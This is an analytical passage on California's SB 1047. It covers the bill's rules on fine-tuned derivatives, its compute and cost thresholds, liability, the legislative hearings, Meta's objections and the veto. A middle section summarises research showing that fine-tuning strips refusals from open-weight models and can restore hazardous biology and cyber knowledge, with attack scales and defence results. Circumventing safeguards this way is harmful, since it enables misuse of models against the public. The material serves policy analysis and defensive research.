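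This was probably a drafting mistake. The wording is the same in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), so it is not a misprint in one edition. The legal blog Inside Global Tech gave yet another reading, that the clause required both at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than 10 million dollars, which would have made the definition of a derivative nearly identical to that of a new covered model. If lawyers summarising the bill disagreed about what the clause meant, developers could not safely rely on it.

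If the bill had become law, a developer would have had trouble arguing that it wasn't responsible for cheap fine-tunes of its model. A copy combined with other software was a derivative regardless of what the combination cost, and people usually run fine-tuned models inside other programs. More importantly, the release ban and the duty to install safeguards applied to the covered model itself as well as to its derivatives. If an attacker got most of what he needed from the published model and the rest from a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning, a court could well have found that the original model had materially enabled the harm. The safety protocol also had to describe how the developer's tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include all fine-tuning, however little it cost.

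The gap would also have produced odd distinctions. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Someone who removed a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without new data, would therefore have made a derivative however little it cost, while someone who achieved the same result with a small set of training examples would not have. No court ever had to decide the question, but one would probably have followed the bill's evident purpose instead of accepting that outcome.

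### What the thresholds cost in 2024

Whether the compute test or the cost test decided who was covered depended on the price of computing. The chip that most developers used for large training runs in 2024 was Nvidia's H100. In a well-run cluster each chip managed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate Meta reported for its own Llama 3 training. That comes to

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

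so fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have taken about 21 million chip-hours. If renting a chip cost between 2 and 4 dollars an hour, a plausible range for 2024, the bill would have been between 42 and 83 million dollars. The compute threshold was therefore the one that counted. Anyone who reached 3 × 10^25 operations had passed 10 million dollars long before.

On the same assumptions, training an original model with 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million to $280 million, so the compute test again determined whether the bill covered it. The cost tests allowed for computing to become cheaper. The $100 million test would have started to exempt models above the compute threshold once the price fell to about $1.40 per H100-hour, and the $10 million test for fine-tuning only once it fell below about 50 cents.

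At these prices, ten million dollars bought between 4 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations. Very few companies fine-tune other people's models on that scale. Because of the gap in the final definition, nearly every fine-tune made in 2024 would, on a literal reading, not have counted as a derivative.

Llama 3.1 would not have been a covered model under the June or August text of SB 1047, so Meta would have had no obligations under the bill for modified copies of it. Meta reported that training the largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is 38 percent of the threshold for a newly trained model. That figure exceeds the bill's lower threshold of 3 × 10^25, but the lower threshold applied only to people who fine-tuned a model that was already covered.

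The April text had a second test, for models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test could have covered a model trained with less compute, but the legislature deleted the test on 5 June. Meta's objection therefore concerned successors to Llama 3.1 that it had not yet released.

### A worked example

Suppose a company spends 150 million dollars on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. The model meets both tests and is a covered model under either text. Three groups then download and fine-tune it. One uses 10^24 operations. The other two use 4 × 10^25 operations each, at a cost of 8 million dollars for one and 40 million dollars for the other. These two prices fall on either side of the August cost test, though they assume cheaper computing than in 2024, when 4 × 10^25 operations would have cost at least 55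 million dollars. The bill would have used market prices at the start of fine-tuning, so a group could not have stayed below the threshold by getting its computing free or at a discount.

| Fine-tuning | Under the 20 June text | Under the August text |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | A derivative. The original developer answers for it and the fine-tuner has no duties | Too cheap for the literal definition of a derivative. The fine-tuner has no duties, and the original developer still answers for its own model |
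| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 8 million dollars | A new covered model. The fine-tuner takes on a developer's full duties | Too cheap to be a new covered model and too large to be a derivative. The fine-tuner has no duties, and the original developer still answers for its own model |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40 million dollars | A new covered model. The fine-tuner takes on a developer's full duties | The same as in June |

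The $8 million group gained most from the August amendments. In June it would have had to write a safety protocol before it began fine-tuning, test the result and certify its compliance every year, but by August it had no duties. Under the 25 percent rule of 5 June, both of the larger fine-tunes would have remained derivatives, because neither exceeded a quarter of the original compute, or 5 × 10^25 operations.

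The original developer's maximum first penalty is the same in June and August:

10% × $150 million = $15 million

A later violation could cost it $45 million. The maximum penalty for the $40 million group is less certain, because the bill based penalties on the compute "used to train the covered model" without specifying whether that included the original training. The maximum is $4 million if the original training is excluded, or $19 million (10 percent of $190 million) if it is included.

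Suppose the small fine-tune removed the model's refusals, and someone used the result for a cyberattack on the power grid that did $600 million of damage. Under the August text, the attack would qualify as a critical harm if the model conducted it or gave precise instructions for it, and if those instructions were not otherwise reasonably available to the public. The Attorney General would then have to show that the original developer broke one of its duties. Because the bill expressly required the developer to consider modifications, it would have a good defence if it had fine-tuned the model before release to see what an attacker could get out of it and had acted on the results, but a poor one if it had tested only the version it meant to publish.

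The developer would owe nothing under the act unless it had violated it. If a violation led to the attack, the developer could face the $15 million penalty and a claim for damages that might approach $600 million. The penalty was small for a company of Meta's size, so damages were the serious financial risk.

The privacy committee's summary made that exposure look worse than the bill's text did. It described "liable defendants" in general as jointly and severally liable, which suggested that a developer might have to pay a penniless attacker's share as well as its own. In both the June and August versions, the clause applied only to affiliated companies that had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. California's ordinary law would have governed how a court divided the damages between a careless developer and a criminal.

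### How far Meta's objection holds

Meta was right that the bill made an original developer answer, in part, for what other people did with its model. Several duties, including those on cybersecurity, shutdown and reporting incidents involving derivatives, applied only to copies the developer controlled. But the duties to test for dangerous derivatives, install safeguards against them and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk also covered derivatives that the developer would never see, made by people it could not identify. These duties therefore placed the greatest burden on companies that published their model weights.

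No version of the bill made a developer liable for misuse simply because it occurred. The 5 June text required a breach of duty for liability, although the California Chamber of Commerce, in opposing it, complained of liability "automatically defaulting to the developer". Under the August text, a developer that had taken reasonable care over safeguards and testing would have met its duties in those areas even if a disaster followed.

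The August text qualified the duties on safeguards, testing and tracing with "reasonable care", but not the release ban. A developer was not to release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm from the model or a derivative. A company could have investigated thoroughly and concluded in good faith that the risk was acceptable, and a court could later have disagreed. The company's care would have been relevant, since courts usually judge whether a risk was unreasonable by what a sensible person could have known at the time, but nothing in the clause made care a complete defence. This clause was the best textual basis for Meta's worry in the final bill.

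The bill also did not explain what made a risk unreasonable. In ordinary negligence law, a court can judge this by weighing the danger against the benefits of the activity and the burden of avoiding the danger. A developer could then have argued that the value of open weights to researchers and small companies justified some added risk. The bill neither endorsed nor excluded this argument, and a jury looking back at a mass-casualty attack might have given it little weight.

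A developer also could not have defended its release by pointing out that a rival's published covered model already gave the same dangerous instructions. Until June the bill had counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The privacy committee dropped that test because it might exclude harm caused by a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator could have used a knife instead. The replacement excluded harms caused by information that was publicly available elsewhere, but by August the other source could not be a covered model or a derivative of one.

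The bill also left unclear where one developer's responsibility ended and the next one's began. It did not define "controlled", so lawyers could have argued over whether a company controls a copy of its model when the licence allows it to withdraw permission to use the model. It also did not settle whether the computing used in successive fine-tunes added up. If one group used 2 × 10^25 operations and another then used 2 × 10^25 more on the result, it was unclear whether the second had created a new covered model. The original developer may have kept some responsibility even after another developer became responsible for the new model, because its protocol had to address the possibility that others would use its model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way.

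### The case for and against the original developer's responsibility

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, Mozilla, EleutherAI (a research group that trains and publishes open models) and Hugging Face (a company that hosts them) made versions of the same objection without sharing Meta's commercial interest. None of the three organisations was likely to train a covered model soon, so they were not trying to escape the duties themselves. They do have a stake in open models remaining available, and Hugging Face's business depends on it. Mozilla criticised the "reasonable assurance" standard in a letter of 8 August, and the legislature dropped the standard less than two weeks later. The change only partly addressed the complaint about vagueness, and the original developer was still responsible for other people's modifications.

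The general objection is that responsibility should follow choice and control. The original developer doesn't decide to remove a model's safeguards or choose an attacker's target, and it can't reverse either decision. If the law still holds the developer responsible, its only sure protection is to keep the weights private, so a bill could have the effect of banning open release even if it doesn't mention a ban. The objection is stronger the less a developer can do to make safeguards last, because a duty of care is of little use to a company that can meet it only by not publishing.

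Supporters of the bill could accept much of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If anyone with a few hundred dollars can turn a published model into a tool for mass killing, the model is unsafe to publish, and the developer should find that out before release. The spring text's definition of a hazardous capability followed this reasoning by including what outside experts could bring out through fine-tuning. After release, nobody is well placed to act. Someone who makes a cheap modification may be anonymous or live abroad, and if he intends harm, a duty to write a safety protocol will not deter him. The original developer is the last party with the money, expertise and opportunity to prevent the harm.

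Existing law also gives some support to the bill's approach. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited the general rule in California's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. That rule has no exception for AI companies. SB 1047 would have preserved it, and it continued to apply after the veto. With or without the bill, courts would have faced the question of how far the rule reaches a company when a stranger alters and misuses its published model. SB 1047 would have added specific duties for developers to meet before release and given a public official the power to enforce them.

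Chamber of Progress also objected to the rule on derivatives, telling the privacy committee that the bill gave the largest existing models, and the models built on them, "special treatment". A company that built on a covered model with modest fine-tuning had no developer's duties, while a company that trained a rival from scratch above the threshold had all of them. Chamber of Progress predicted fewer new models and stronger incumbents. If that was right, the rule that Meta described as a burden on open-weight developers would also have given other companies a reason to build on those developers' models. Both effects are possible at once, because the rule would have put more legal risk on the original developer for each release and less on the people using its model.

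The supporters' argument is strongest for a model that would give real help with a weapon of mass destruction after a cheap modification. In that case, the release ban would have worked as intended by preventing an open release. The argument is weaker for a model whose dangers are uncertain, as they would have been in most cases a developer faced. The developer would then have had to decide how much testing was enough under a standard that no court had yet applied, knowing that it could not take the model back after release. Whether reasonable care left any room for open release at that scale depended on how well safeguards survive deliberate modification, which the bill's text could not settle.

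## Experiments on how far a developer can guard against later changes

Sherman's complaint about open-source providers rests on the assumption that a developer cannot control what happens to a model once other people have its weights. By the end of 2023, researchers had found that the refusals trained into open-weight models were easy to remove. Some have responded by trying to build safeguards that last, while others have assumed that safeguards will fail and measured how dangerous a model would be without them.

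Much of the evidence concerns the difference between what a model will do and what information it contains. A model trained to refuse a question about a pathogen may still contain the answer, which someone who modifies the model could then extract. Modifying a model can't reveal an answer it never learned unless someone teaches it that answer.

### Training a model to resist tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, proposed a method called TAR in August 2024, the month the California Legislature settled on a standard of reasonable care. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety. They applied the method to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

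TAR rehearses tampering during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, each a small update of the weights, to bring dangerous knowledge back. It then adjusts the original so that the next attempt will work less well. For biology and cybersecurity, the training minimised a sum that was roughly

4 × (success of the simulated tampering) + 1 × (loss of ordinary ability)

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test that the Center had helped publish in March 2024. Guessing gives a score of 25 percent. They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on the protected model, each 500 steps long by default, and compared its defence with four others.

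| Percent correct | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge, unprotected model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| The same with TAR, before tampering | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| The same with TAR, average after tampering | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Best other defence, average after tampering | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary knowledge, without and with TAR | 67.3 and 54.7 | 68.2 and 56.5 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

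On these averages, TAR kept scores for dangerous knowledge close to guessing but lowered scores for ordinary knowledge by about 11 points. It did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, 63.9 percent of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model.

An average is a poor measure of security because an attacker needs only one success. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original tests on the biology model five times each, allowing for ordinary random variation. In the attacker's best run of each test, the model's score recovered to more than 60 percent, close to its score without protection. Small changes to the set-up made the recovery more reliable. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while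 a later version, which cites these re-tests, claims "hundreds of steps".

Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had damaged the model more than the original tests suggested. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also became more willing to comply with harmful requests outside the protected subject. Few developers would publish a model in that condition, so the experiment doesn't show that Meta could have protected Llama this way and kept it useful.

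*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, reached much the same result. It tested 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help), and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. Tampering could push all 21 models above 0.74. The TAR version did somewhat better than the unprotected model, with a worst score 0.12 lower, but its general knowledge score had dropped from about 45 to 18 percent before any tampering.

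The researchers then tested seven published defences on three models. None held up against the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. The results were better against a weakened attack. After tuning, one defence cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only to 0.41. Such defences may therefore stop a casual attempt. They could also help customers who mean no harm, since Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken a model's refusals.

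*TamperBench* has two limits that matter for SB 1047. It measures whether a model will help with harmful requests in general, not whether it could help someone kill thousands of people. It also leaves out defences that remove knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. Trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results, but these models too were probably well below the bill's compute threshold.

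### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also keep hazardous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The work came from the British government's AI Security Institute, Oxford University and EleutherAI, one of the groups that had objected to SB 1047's rule on modified copies.

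The researchers' stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the main training documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder form of the biology test, in which they could not compare the possible answers, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability.

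The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the defences that the researchers had added to finished models for comparison.

By the rule of thumb for training compute, this fine-tuning took

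6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

or about 0.06 percent of the original training. SB 1047's limit for modified copies, 3 × 10^25 operations, was 30 percent of the minimum for a covered model. Relative to the original training, an attack could therefore have been some 500 times longer than the one in the experiment and still have produced a copy for which the original developer was responsible.

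O'Brien and colleagues wrote that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can cheaply run thousands. They expected the scarcity of good data to be a greater obstacle. The biology texts they used were deliberately harmless substitutes for dangerous material, taken from a research project that had spent over 200,000 dollars on its datasets and tests. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

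Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the missing information. A filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given the summary of a scientific paper. A second defence, added after training, reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The seriousness of the failure depends on where the information comes from. If a model can find it with a search engine, a person can too, so the model adds less. The failure would be more serious if the information came from a specialist's private notes.

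Filtering also suits only some harms. Knowledge of how to handle a particular virus comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove most of them. Rudeness and readiness to obey harmful instructions do not depend on precise facts, and related experiments found that filtering out toxic text gave no consistent protection. The researchers had no results for cyberattacks, where filtering is likely to be harder because much of what an attacker needs to know also makes a model a good programmer.

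OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution about larger models. When it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, it removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the larger gpt-oss model still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it, but it suggests that a developer can't count on a modest filter to make a capable model ignorant.

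### Measuring the worst case before release

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, mainly wanted to find out how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss, and assumed that its refusals would not last. Before the release in August 2025, they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They kept these versions private. The attacker they had in mind was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

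OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. One was whether a modified model could reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The other was whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology.

In biology, the modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests and found the modified model about level with o3 on average. The modified model was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released.

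In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. The modified model performed worse than o3 throughout, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field.

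OpenAI was assessing its own product against its own threshold and comparing it with another of its own models. The margin in biology was also narrow, because OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High only weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better data, better tools or further training on the filtered biology material might have produced a more dangerous model. Their comparison with rival open models was rough because they had not fine-tuned those models in the same way. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter.

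The findings also go out of date quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. On either estimate, test results from August 2025 are a poor guide to the open models of late 2026. The assessment of gpt-oss itself could also become too optimistic, because an attacker can combine an old model with tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested it.

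The approach has nevertheless gained support. The Singapore document says that assessing an open model's worst case requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, recommends treating such tests as a necessary step before release, and adds that current safeguards typically fail across the full range of possible modifications. In July 2025, a month before OpenAI's study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) noted that Meta generally did not report quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Meta may have made unpublished estimates, but outsiders could not check them.

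### What the law could reasonably ask

If a law made developers prevent all misuse of an open-weight model, it would require something that no experiment has achieved. On this point the evidence strongly supports Meta. A determined attacker can remove a model's refusals, and the best result for removing knowledge covers only one subject, in small models, against a limited amount of later training. The International AI Safety Report lists how well safeguards for open models work in practice as a key gap in the evidence.

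SB 1047 did not require developers to prevent all misuse, though the June standard of reasonable assurance came closer to requiring this than the August standard of reasonable care. No developer could honestly have given reasonable assurance based on a model's refusals. A developer would have had to show that the model was not dangerous enough to matter even without them, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

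Developers can measure the worst case before release for biology and cybersecurity, with the uncertainty that OpenAI described. The companies the bill covered could also afford to do so. Spending $9 million on computing for such a study would be less than a tenth of the $100 million that a model had to cost to be covered. Skilled staff and expert data may be harder to find than the money. For less studied harms, a developer would first have to devise the tests, and a reassuring result can always mean that the testers missed something an attacker will find.

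Under the August text of the bill, a developer could not excuse a dangerous release by showing that another covered model was just as dangerous. OpenAI's comparison with rival models would therefore have counted for less than its comparison with a fixed danger level.

Reasonable care concerns what a developer does with such evidence. For biological weapons, a careful developer can filter its training data, test modified versions of the model, and withhold the weights if the results are alarming. For cyberattacks, it can also test and withhold, but it has no proven way to keep a highly capable model from helping attackers after publishing it. No experiment can show how much testing a court would consider sufficient.

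The research on failed safeguards also supports holding developers responsible. Tamirisa and colleagues pointed out that a company whose model can easily be used to cause critical harm may unintentionally fail to take the care that existing law requires. By the end of 2024, every large developer had reason to know that refusals would not survive later changes to a model, so one that relied on them alone could hardly have claimed to be surprised when they were removed.

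What counts as careful has also changed since Sherman's letter. The study by Wallace and colleagues appeared more than a year later, and they found little earlier work on open-weight releases. In June 2024, Meta could have argued that no developer had published a worst-case study of this kind for others to follow. If SB 1047 had become law, a court comparing developers' safety protocols after August 2025 could have considered OpenAI's tests.

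## Hearings, public statements and the veto of SB 1047

Most of these experiments came too late for the legislators who voted on SB 1047, who relied on letters, staff analyses and short hearings. At the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July 2024, each side had two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each, according to the transcript published by the news organisation CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position.

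Meta did not testify at that hearing, which took place a week after Sherman sent his letter. No one spoke for the company at the hearings on 23 April (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, 2024) or 18 June (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024) either.

| Hearing | Main witnesses against the bill | Groups with ties to Meta that registered opposition | Committee vote |
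|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Governmental Organization, 23 April | Ben Golombek, California Chamber of Commerce | TechNet | 11 to 0 |
| Assembly Privacy, 18 June | A speaker from a San Diego weather-forecasting company; Ronak Daylami, California Chamber of Commerce | TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress | 8 to 0 |
| Assembly Judiciary, 2 July | Laura Bennett, California Chamber of Commerce; Ion Stoica, Berkeley | TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress | 9 to 1 |

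At the two Assembly hearings, the groups with ties to Meta stated their opposition without giving reasons. In April, TechNet's representative had also said he agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce and looked forward to working on amendments. These appearances reveal little about Meta's own reasoning.

At an earlier hearing, on 2 April, Wiener tried to connect one group's testimony to Meta. He pointed out that Chamber of Progress had warned that the bill would lock in the big technology companies, although its members included Google, Meta and Amazon (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). That was a reasonable comment on the group's interests, but it does not justify attributing the testimony to Meta.

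### The argument about other people's copies

The California Chamber of Commerce, a general business association with nearly 15,000 members, raised the misuse argument at all three hearings. CalChamber (2024) had already told legislators in an April letter that the bill made developers liable for failing to foresee and block harmful uses of their models by others, and that it impeded open source. Golombek repeated the point on 23 April and complained that developers would be liable even when outsiders got round a model's safeguards. Sherman made the same core argument to the legislature about two months later.

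On 18 June Daylami welcomed the privacy committee's rewrite as the most substantial change so far, though she had not finished analysing it. She thought developing AI in the state would remain risky, if only because developers could be liable for what others did with their models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, responded to the open-source complaint about shutdown by saying that developers would have to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. She added that the committee expected them to test a model before releasing it. Her answer did not address the duty to guard against dangerous derivatives after release, and she deferred questions of liability to the Judiciary Committee.

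The weather forecaster conceded that the bill would not cover his company's model. He worried that someone might misuse the larger model his product was built on, and that its developer would then have to shut it down. This was a more concrete version of Sherman's claim about startups, but it applied mainly to models that a company rents out. If he ran a downloaded open-weight model on his own machines, the developer would have no duty to shut down his copy. He had more reason to fear that developers would stop publishing new models.

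On 2 July, Bennett compared a model to a powerful engine. She said the bill was like requiring the engine's designer to certify that nobody could use it to build a dangerous car, and then making the designer automatically liable for any harm. Both claims misdescribed the bill. The developer had to certify that it had complied with the bill's requirements, and it was liable only if it had broken one of them. Wiener replied that the bill asked for no guarantee and that engine makers also have to follow safety rules when they design their products.

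Neither version of the analogy quite fits an open-weight model. An engine maker can design against ordinary wear and foreseeable mistakes, but the developer of an open-weight model also has to account for people who deliberately remove its safeguards. Bennett did not use this difference to argue that the duty was unfair, nor did Wiener use it to argue for more caution before release, though either could have.

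Kalra then asked about liability once a model had become open source. Wiener replied that people harmed by an open model could already sue its developer. He said the amended bill no longer required developers to shut down copies they didn't possess, and that the original developer was no longer responsible for a model once someone had fine-tuned it past a certain threshold.

All three were accurate, but Wiener did not mention that the original developer remained responsible for every copy below the threshold, as nearly all of them would have been. Two weeks earlier, the privacy committee's staff had doubted in writing that a developer could guarantee safety across so much fine-tuning. No member of the Judiciary Committee raised the point, so the hearing did not cover the strongest part of Meta's objection, which a witness from Meta could have presented.

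### How much liability the bill added

On liability, Wiener mainly replied that SB 1047 was far narrower than existing law. Anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size, but only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's liability provisions. When Joe Patterson, a Republican member of both Assembly committees, asked on 18 June whether the bill would stop lawsuits under existing law, Wiener said it would not.

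The bill would therefore have added a narrow liability to whatever developers already had. Wiener told Patterson on 2 July that the bill's advantage was that it defined what a developer had to do. But a company deciding whether to publish a model would have had to consider both the new liability and the old. Wiener also acknowledged that the courts had not settled how existing law applied when someone else misused a model. A lawsuit based on a clear new duty could have been easier to win than one based on that unsettled law.

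He also described the bill as milder than it was. On 18 June he said that a developer that had done the safety evaluation was protected, but under the text such a developer could still breach the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. On 2 July he said developers could be sued only if they had broken the rules and a catastrophe had followed, although the 20 June text allowed penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. Wiener accepted changes to the enforcement section on 2 July. These evidently did not settle the matter, because Anthropic was still asking three weeks later for an end to enforcement before harm.

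Patterson told Wiener that nobody else, for or against the bill, had described it to him as "light touch". He thought testing was a good idea, but worried that the penalties were too heavy for something companies were only beginning to do.

### What testing would involve

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave the privacy committee an estimate that neither Sherman's published arguments nor Wiener's reply to them had contained. His organisation took no position on the bill. He said that, for the models of the time, safety testing of this kind took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, $5 million of testing would have been

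5 ÷ 100 = 5 percent

of the training cost. These figures count against the claim that testing was impossible or ruinously expensive. Painter added that methods were still emerging and differed between companies, which supports Sherman's point that there was no agreed standard. An open-weight developer might also have paid more, because it would have needed to test versions of its model that it had fine-tuned to be dangerous.

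Stoica thought a legal requirement was premature. At the Judiciary hearing he proposed that the state fund research to understand the risks and publish credible benchmarks. He argued that companies would use the benchmarks because customers and competitors would notice if they didn't, and that the state could make testing compulsory later if that failed. He compared AI to the car industry in 1900. Wiener answered that a massive number of people had died by the time governments regulated cars in the 1960s.

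Stoica's proposal depends on harms appearing gradually enough for legislators to respond, which is reasonable to expect of many products but less so of a weapon that kills thousands of people at once. He also said the bill tried to make models safe by limiting their cost and compute, but the bill limited neither and used them only to decide which developers had duties.

Damon Connolly, a committee member, asked the opponents whether the public should rely on voluntary promises when the harm could be catastrophic. The bill's supporters repeatedly cited Meta on this point. On 18 June Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said Meta was one of the companies that had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul the month before. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the Judiciary Committee that such promises were unreliable, and accused Meta of disbanding its responsible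 AI team on a Friday evening so that nobody would notice. Nobody from Meta was present to respond.

### Meta's public remarks in August

In early August Kevin McKinley met the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times. He said Meta was "aligned with the way (Wiener) describes the bill" and with Wiener's goals, but remained concerned about the bill's effect on innovation, particularly open-source innovation. McKinley could consistently endorse Wiener's description and oppose the bill, given how far the description had departed from the text in July. He also called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" (to redline a bill is to mark up its text with proposed changes).

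McKinley was speaking about the July version. On 15 August Wiener announced amendments that, among other things, changed the legal standard for developers to reasonable care and removed the perjury penalty. Meta declined to discuss them, the Los Angeles Times reported, so it did not say publicly at that point whether the new standard had met any of its concerns about modified copies. The company had also declined to make McKinley available for a CalMatters story, republished by Local News Matters as *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), which reported that the large technology companies had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Meta's view of those protections remains unknown.

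Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much less reserved. He argued on X that governments should regulate the applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He predicted that developers would stop distributing open models if they were liable for bad uses of products built on their technology. The prediction matches Sherman's letter, but the principle goes further, because it would rule out almost any safety duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, whereas Sherman and McKinley both said they shared Wiener's aims. LeCun was posting under his own name, so his posts don't establish that the company held the same principle.

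People outside Meta also wanted the law to focus on how AI is used. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, told Fortune (2024) that practical legislation would deal with things like autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning fraud. Such laws suit harms caused by identifiable businesses, but they do less to stop someone who wants to build a biological weapon, since that person is already willing to break the law.

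The AI Alliance, which Meta had launched with IBM, also opposed the bill, according to Transformer. Its position is consistent with Meta's but does not show which provisions Meta most wanted to change.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered possible support for SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. Hank Dempsey, who handled the company's state and local policy, made the offer in a 23 July letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Anthropic wanted the law to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, with less enforcement before any harm had occurred. It also wanted to remove the planned Frontier Model Division from the bill. Wiener told Lawfare's podcast that he was "quite open" to dropping the Division.

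The August amendments largely granted both requests, and Wiener said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. The bill would have regulated Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was substantially better and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

Anthropic's success shows that a company could get the bill amended by offering Wiener specific changes, but Meta might not have done equally well. Anthropic kept its weights private, so the rule on other people's fine-tuning barely affected it, and it could concentrate on enforcement and the new agency. Meta's difficulty was with the central duty to guard against dangerous derivatives. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI complained that the amendments might appease a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for academics and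 the open-source community.

Still, Meta could have proposed specific changes, such as a much lower fine-tuning threshold or a rule that a developer could meet its duty on derivatives by testing deliberately modified versions of its model to an agreed standard. Wiener had already rewritten the shutdown duty after complaints from open-source programmers, and he told the Judiciary Committee that he was "all ears" if someone wanted different language on testing. Meta may have made such proposals privately, but in public it argued against the bill without offering replacement text.

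### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message to the Senate, he agreed with some of Meta's arguments and rejected another, but did not mention the one about modified copies.

| Meta's argument | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|
| The bill fundamentally misunderstands AI | Partly agreed. He criticised the use of cost and compute to decide which models to regulate |
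| There are no existing standards for the tests | Partly agreed. He wanted rules based on evidence and science, and noted that a federal institute was preparing guidance |
| The duties on open-source providers are unrealistic | Did not mention open models, modified copies or developers' liability for them |
| Startups would find it harder to compete | Did not mention startups |
| The bill would deter innovation in California | Agreed in general terms, and stressed how many leading AI companies the state has |
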